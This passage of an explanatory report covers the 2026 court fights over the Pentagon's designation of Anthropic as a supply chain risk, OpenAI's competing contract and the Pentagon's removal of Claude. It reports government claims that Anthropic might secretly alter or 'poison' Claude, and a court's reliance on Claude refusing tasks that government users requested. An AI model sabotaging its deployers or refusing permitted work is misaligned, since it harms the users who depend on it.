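The email has a possible innocent explanation. If the danger came from certain contract terms, a contract without them would remove it, so a negotiator could sincerely want both the designation and the deal. But the government's lawyers later abandoned this explanation and told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. A new contract would not have removed that danger, and it is difficult to see why Michael was so close to an agreement with a company likely to commit sabotage.

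### Two suits, two results

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that under the 2018 law, only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review action taken under Section 4713. Anthropic therefore filed its other challenges, to Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, in the California court.

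On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that put things back as they were before Trump's post. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, but did not make an emergency request to suspend the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May 19 argument, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental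 black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

Lin gave final judgment on August 27, without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, which she found Anthropic had barely argued. On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Henderson dissented.

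### Whether a supplier must mean harm

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company that openly argues about contract terms. The law requires an adversary, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If it did, the law would hardly limit the defense secretary.

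Katsas was interpreting Section 4713, which uses the phrase "any person". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, quotes his main steps. He read "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" a product, and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

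Henderson used the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and reached the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

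Because the two statutes use different words, both courts could in principle be right about the law. The wording of Section 4713 partly supports each side. Sabotage is hostile by definition, and "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant other hostile acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and chose not to write "adversary", which suggests a broader meaning.

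Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because most software licenses restrict what customers may do, so the majority's definition would cover a great many ordinary vendors. Their main remaining protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary, and on that question the majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

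### Punishing speech or rejecting a contract term

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticizing it, but the government may generally turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause and publicly explained why, and either act might have provoked the Pentagon.

Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern in that time. Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute had reached the press. He and Trump attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael listed its public statements among his reasons. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin held that it had not proved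 this. When she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, he would not answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's explanation and held that it excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI. The majority described Anthropic's speech more narrowly than Lin did, who was mostly concerned with the company's criticism of the Pentagon.

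The timing that Lin stressed doesn't show whether Anthropic was punished for Amodei's refusal or for his public criticism, because both were in his statement of February 26, one day before the punishment. Hegseth's threat two days before that statement supports the Pentagon's case, because he made it in a private meeting and tied it to the clause, not to what Anthropic told reporters. But Michael's memorandum cites the company's behavior in the press, which helps Anthropic because that behavior has no obvious bearing on whether its software is safe.

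The best evidence of retaliation is how broad the government's response was. It banned Anthropic at agencies with no role in national security and ordered private companies to stop dealing with the company, and a dispute over military contract terms explains neither step. Such a dispute might explain an exclusion from Pentagon work, which was the only measure before the D.C. Circuit.

### Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer

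Lin held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Because officials had branded Anthropic a danger to the country and taken away its right to compete for federal work, she found that they had to warn it first and show it the unclassified evidence, unless they faced a real emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin reasoned that an earlier warning might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models.

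She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Section 3252 and the Pentagon's regulations require. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, not the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but nobody had amended the regulation.

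The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly, gave its reasons and then let the company contest them. Section 4713 expressly allows later notice when the need is urgent. Anthropic told the court it received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19.

The Pentagon's claim of urgency is the weak part of its position. Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts. The Pentagon could argue that removing Claude overnight would have been even more dangerous, but that does not explain why it couldn't spend a week hearing Anthropic's reply.

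### The fear of altered models, and Claude's refusals

The Pentagon's account of the technical danger changed during the litigation. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only updates. By the final judgment, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

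Lin found no support for that either. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found anything malicious. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it lacked "trust" in Anthropic, but Lin found no evidence that gave reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

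The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the exclusion in the way Anthropic ordinarily builds Claude, without relying on any act of sabotage. The company trains its models to follow a written "constitution" of values and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. It added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform.

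In the California case, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 case of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin considered it a minor product problem, since the agency did not have Claude Gov and nothing suggested that anyone there suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's solution. Under the majority's approach, however, such an explanation would not matter, because a refusal denies the user a function whatever the reason.

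The courts also disagreed about the operation. Lin noted Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in it, and Michael's own memorandum called that use "clearly permitted" under the existing contract. It is therefore hard to see what the Pentagon was still uncertain about.

The majority has a fair point that Anthropic's lack of access to a model does not rule out refusals, since the model may still refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it. But testing should catch many such refusals, and Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Other companies' models refuse requests too. Anthropic differed in having rejected the Pentagon's clause, which gave officials some reason to wonder how it would train the next version. Those doubts justify testing the next version carefully or buying from another company, but they are a weak reason to declare Anthropic a national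 security risk.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case against Lin's decision. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 15 for Anthropic. Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argued that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The uncertainty is real, but Lin left the Pentagon free to end it by dropping Claude. Thayer's argument is a much better reason to drop Claude than to impose the measures she struck down.

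### What is still in force

Lin gave Anthropic a permanent injunction and set aside the Pentagon's actions in her case, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) report on the blog Techdirt. Her judgment did not touch Section 4713, so Anthropic's loss in Washington leaves a substantial exclusion in place. This was the position in late November 2026:

| Government action | What it prohibited | Status |
|---|---|---|
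| Trump's order | Use of Claude by any federal agency | Blocked for the agencies that had acted on it |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Set aside |
| Section 4713 exclusion | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and use of Claude by contractors in covered work for the Pentagon | In force |

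A few agencies and offices, including the National Endowment for the Arts, won dismissal because there was no evidence that they had carried out Trump's order. For Pentagon work, the Section 4713 exclusion has much the same effect as what Lin had forbidden under the other law. A contractor may still sell to the Pentagon and use Claude for its other work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed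 rulings that favored the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely grant rehearing. The government also had 60 days to appeal Lin's final judgment, and the Ninth Circuit's docket would show whether it did.

Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her injunction allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Even if Anthropic won completely on rehearing, it would gain only the right to compete for the Pentagon's business.

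## What became of government use of Claude after the ban

Civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days of Trump's post. The March 26 injunction suspended his order but did not require agencies to resume using Claude, so any that had switched to another supplier could stay with the new one. The Pentagon kept removing Claude because the exclusion under Section 4713 remained in force.

### Contractors and business customers

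Defense contractors reacted just as fast. The formal designation required them to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work, RTÉ reported. In early March, Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cited Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, an investor in defense start-ups. He said ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, because companies with large defense contracts read the rules very strictly. Even so, the ten companies dropped Claude only for defense work, which is roughly what the law required and much less than Hegseth's post demanded.

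Anthropic tried to keep its other customers. On the day of the post, it told them that Hegseth lacked the legal authority to stop military contractors from doing business with it. On March 5, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. More than one hundred business customers still contacted the company with questions, though this does not mean they cancelled. The dispute also brought in customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described "a flood of new users" who admired Amodei's stand.

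### The revenue forecast and the securities filing

During the litigation, Anthropic forecast that the government's actions would cost it revenue. It had a strong incentive to forecast a large loss, because a company asking a court for emergency relief has to show that it faces serious harm. It also made the forecast in the first weeks, when nobody knew how many customers would take Hegseth's post literally.

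As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn, it warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company said the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections, however the court cases end (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

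These warnings are weaker evidence of damage than they sound. Companies list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over an omitted risk. This prospectus also came eight months after the ban, yet "may experience" still refers to the future.

Any loss was probably small compared with Anthropic's whole business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. The full $200 million ceiling of the July 2025 agreement, spread evenly over two years, comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of that revenue. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers 45 percent growth slow for Anthropic. He does not blame the Pentagon for this, but points mainly to a period when the company's models were weaker relative to rivals' and to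 problems with data retention, and mentions a possible seasonal dip.

That comparison leaves out sales to contractors and the larger defense contracts that might have followed. It also cannot show how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. But the fear that the designation would cripple the company has not come true.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On the morning of February 27, hours before the deadline, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines. He also told CNBC he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). By the end of the day, OpenAI had its own agreement to put models on classified networks.

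The government had more than one alternative to Claude. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted "lawful" use as the standard for their existing Pentagon contracts, and that xAI had that week become the second company, after Anthropic, to win approval for classified settings.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two, which resemble Anthropic's, prohibit mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The third prohibits high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

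The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. It first allows use "for all lawful purposes", which was the Pentagon's position, and then forbids the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, this clause appears to permit any autonomous weapon that the directive permits. Anthropic's ban would have covered those weapons too.

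OpenAI's better technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, and OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone's own computer). A drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its communications does need the model on board. This is less obviously true of a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data center. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice that its model was being used this way.

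The first version was also weak on surveillance. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that location data anyone can buy is not private, or that monitoring under an internal rule is not unconstrained. After widespread criticism, Altman announced on March 2 that the two sides had added stricter terms, The Intercept (2026) reported. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, and explicitly applies this ban to the use of personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

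| | Anthropic's final terms | OpenAI's terms from March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased data | Banned | Apparently banned, if deliberate |
| Use by the NSA | Allowed, including on foreign intelligence intercepts | Excluded without a new agreement |
| The company's control after deployment | None; it cannot see prompts or change the model | Runs and updates its own filters; cleared staff take part |

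OpenAI ended up with surveillance terms close to what Anthropic had wanted, and with stricter terms on the NSA. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" still leave room for disagreement. Fortune pointed out that intelligence agencies may lawfully process Americans' data collected "incidentally" while targeting someone else.

OpenAI also says its contract is tied to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. The requirements on weapons testing cite Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", which the Pentagon can rewrite.

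OpenAI's agreement makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to understand. Michael had described Anthropic's contract terms as an "operational veto", although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over the safety systems around its models and could update its filters while the military was using them, which gave it a far more practical way to interrupt an operation. If the accounts of the February talks are right, the Pentagon refused Anthropic a restriction on bulk commercial data and gave OpenAI a similar one within days. Public criticism may have changed the Pentagon's mind. The Pentagon may also have cared less about the limits than about whether a supplier first accepted "all lawful purposes" as the rule.

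### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei sent his staff a memo about the OpenAI agreement within hours of its announcement. The Information, a technology news site, obtained the memo and reported on it on March 4. According to Semafor, Amodei railed against OpenAI in the memo and called Trump a petty dictator.

When the memo leaked, the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute so that the military could keep Claude, people involved in the discussions told Semafor. Michael had emailed Amodei that same morning to say the two sides were very close. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, so the leak cannot have caused it, but it may well have ended the best chance of undoing it by agreement.

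Amodei apologized the next day "for the tone of the post". He said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", that he had written it on a difficult day, and that it was already out of date. He also said that Anthropic had not leaked it. He did not withdraw any particular criticism of OpenAI, and said that even OpenAI had later called the announcement of its deal confusing. He was much warmer toward the Pentagon, saying that it and Anthropic had "much more in common" than they had differences.

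OpenAI had by then answered the arguments in Amodei's public statement of February 26. It said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had agreed to make this explicit in the contract. It wrote, "We don't know why Anthropic could not reach this deal". OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain risk designation. Fortune reported that OpenAI conceded that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". That description seems fair, because OpenAI took the work on the day Anthropic lost it and needed three more days to get the protection on surveillance that its own red lines implied.

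### Removing Claude from military systems

In his March 5 statement, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude while the government switched away from it, rather than use the military's dependence as leverage. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could have Anthropic's models at "nominal cost", with support from its engineers, for as long as the switch took and the government allowed. He argued that troops should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The United States was then at war with Iran, and the military reportedly used Claude in those operations too.

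The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. It wrote on X that by June 15 it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 percent complete on classified systems and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Trump's six-month deadline had passed on August 27, so the Pentagon was a little late, but it had replaced most of a deeply embedded product in about half a year.

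The most important case was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military system for combining data and supporting the choice of targets. Michael said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In October the Pentagon announced that its use of Claude had ended, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if Palantir had moved the main functions early and left Claude running in a smaller part. Otherwise Michael was wrong about Maven, which he had singled out as finished. Outsiders cannot check, because the system is classified and Anthropic cannot see who is using its models there.

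Claude's replacements in Maven include newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that military users liked ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. His account is weak evidence about the models, because he had led the fight with Anthropic and offered no test results. An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let people build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so Claude might have done no better there.

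Michael's best argument for the change was that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model, whichever company made it, because the leading model changes so often. This has little to do with Anthropic's conduct. Using several models is a sensible policy, but the Pentagon could have adopted it without excluding any company. Excluding one of the main developers could also leave the Pentagon without the best model available.

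### Mythos and the rest of the government

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April the company announced Mythos, a model meant for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed the government on it. Amodei went to the White House on April 17. The press later reported that NASA and the NSA were using Mythos. The NSA's use is more surprising because the agency is part of the Pentagon, which was telling the courts that it could not trust Anthropic's software. These reports fit the view that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms much better than they fit its claim that the software was dangerous.

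This cooperation did not protect Anthropic from other parts of the government. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. Fortune reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the restrictions. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored both models, but the company warned in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard. Any agency that depends on Mythos therefore risks losing access because of another agency's actions.

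On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts, the company joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.
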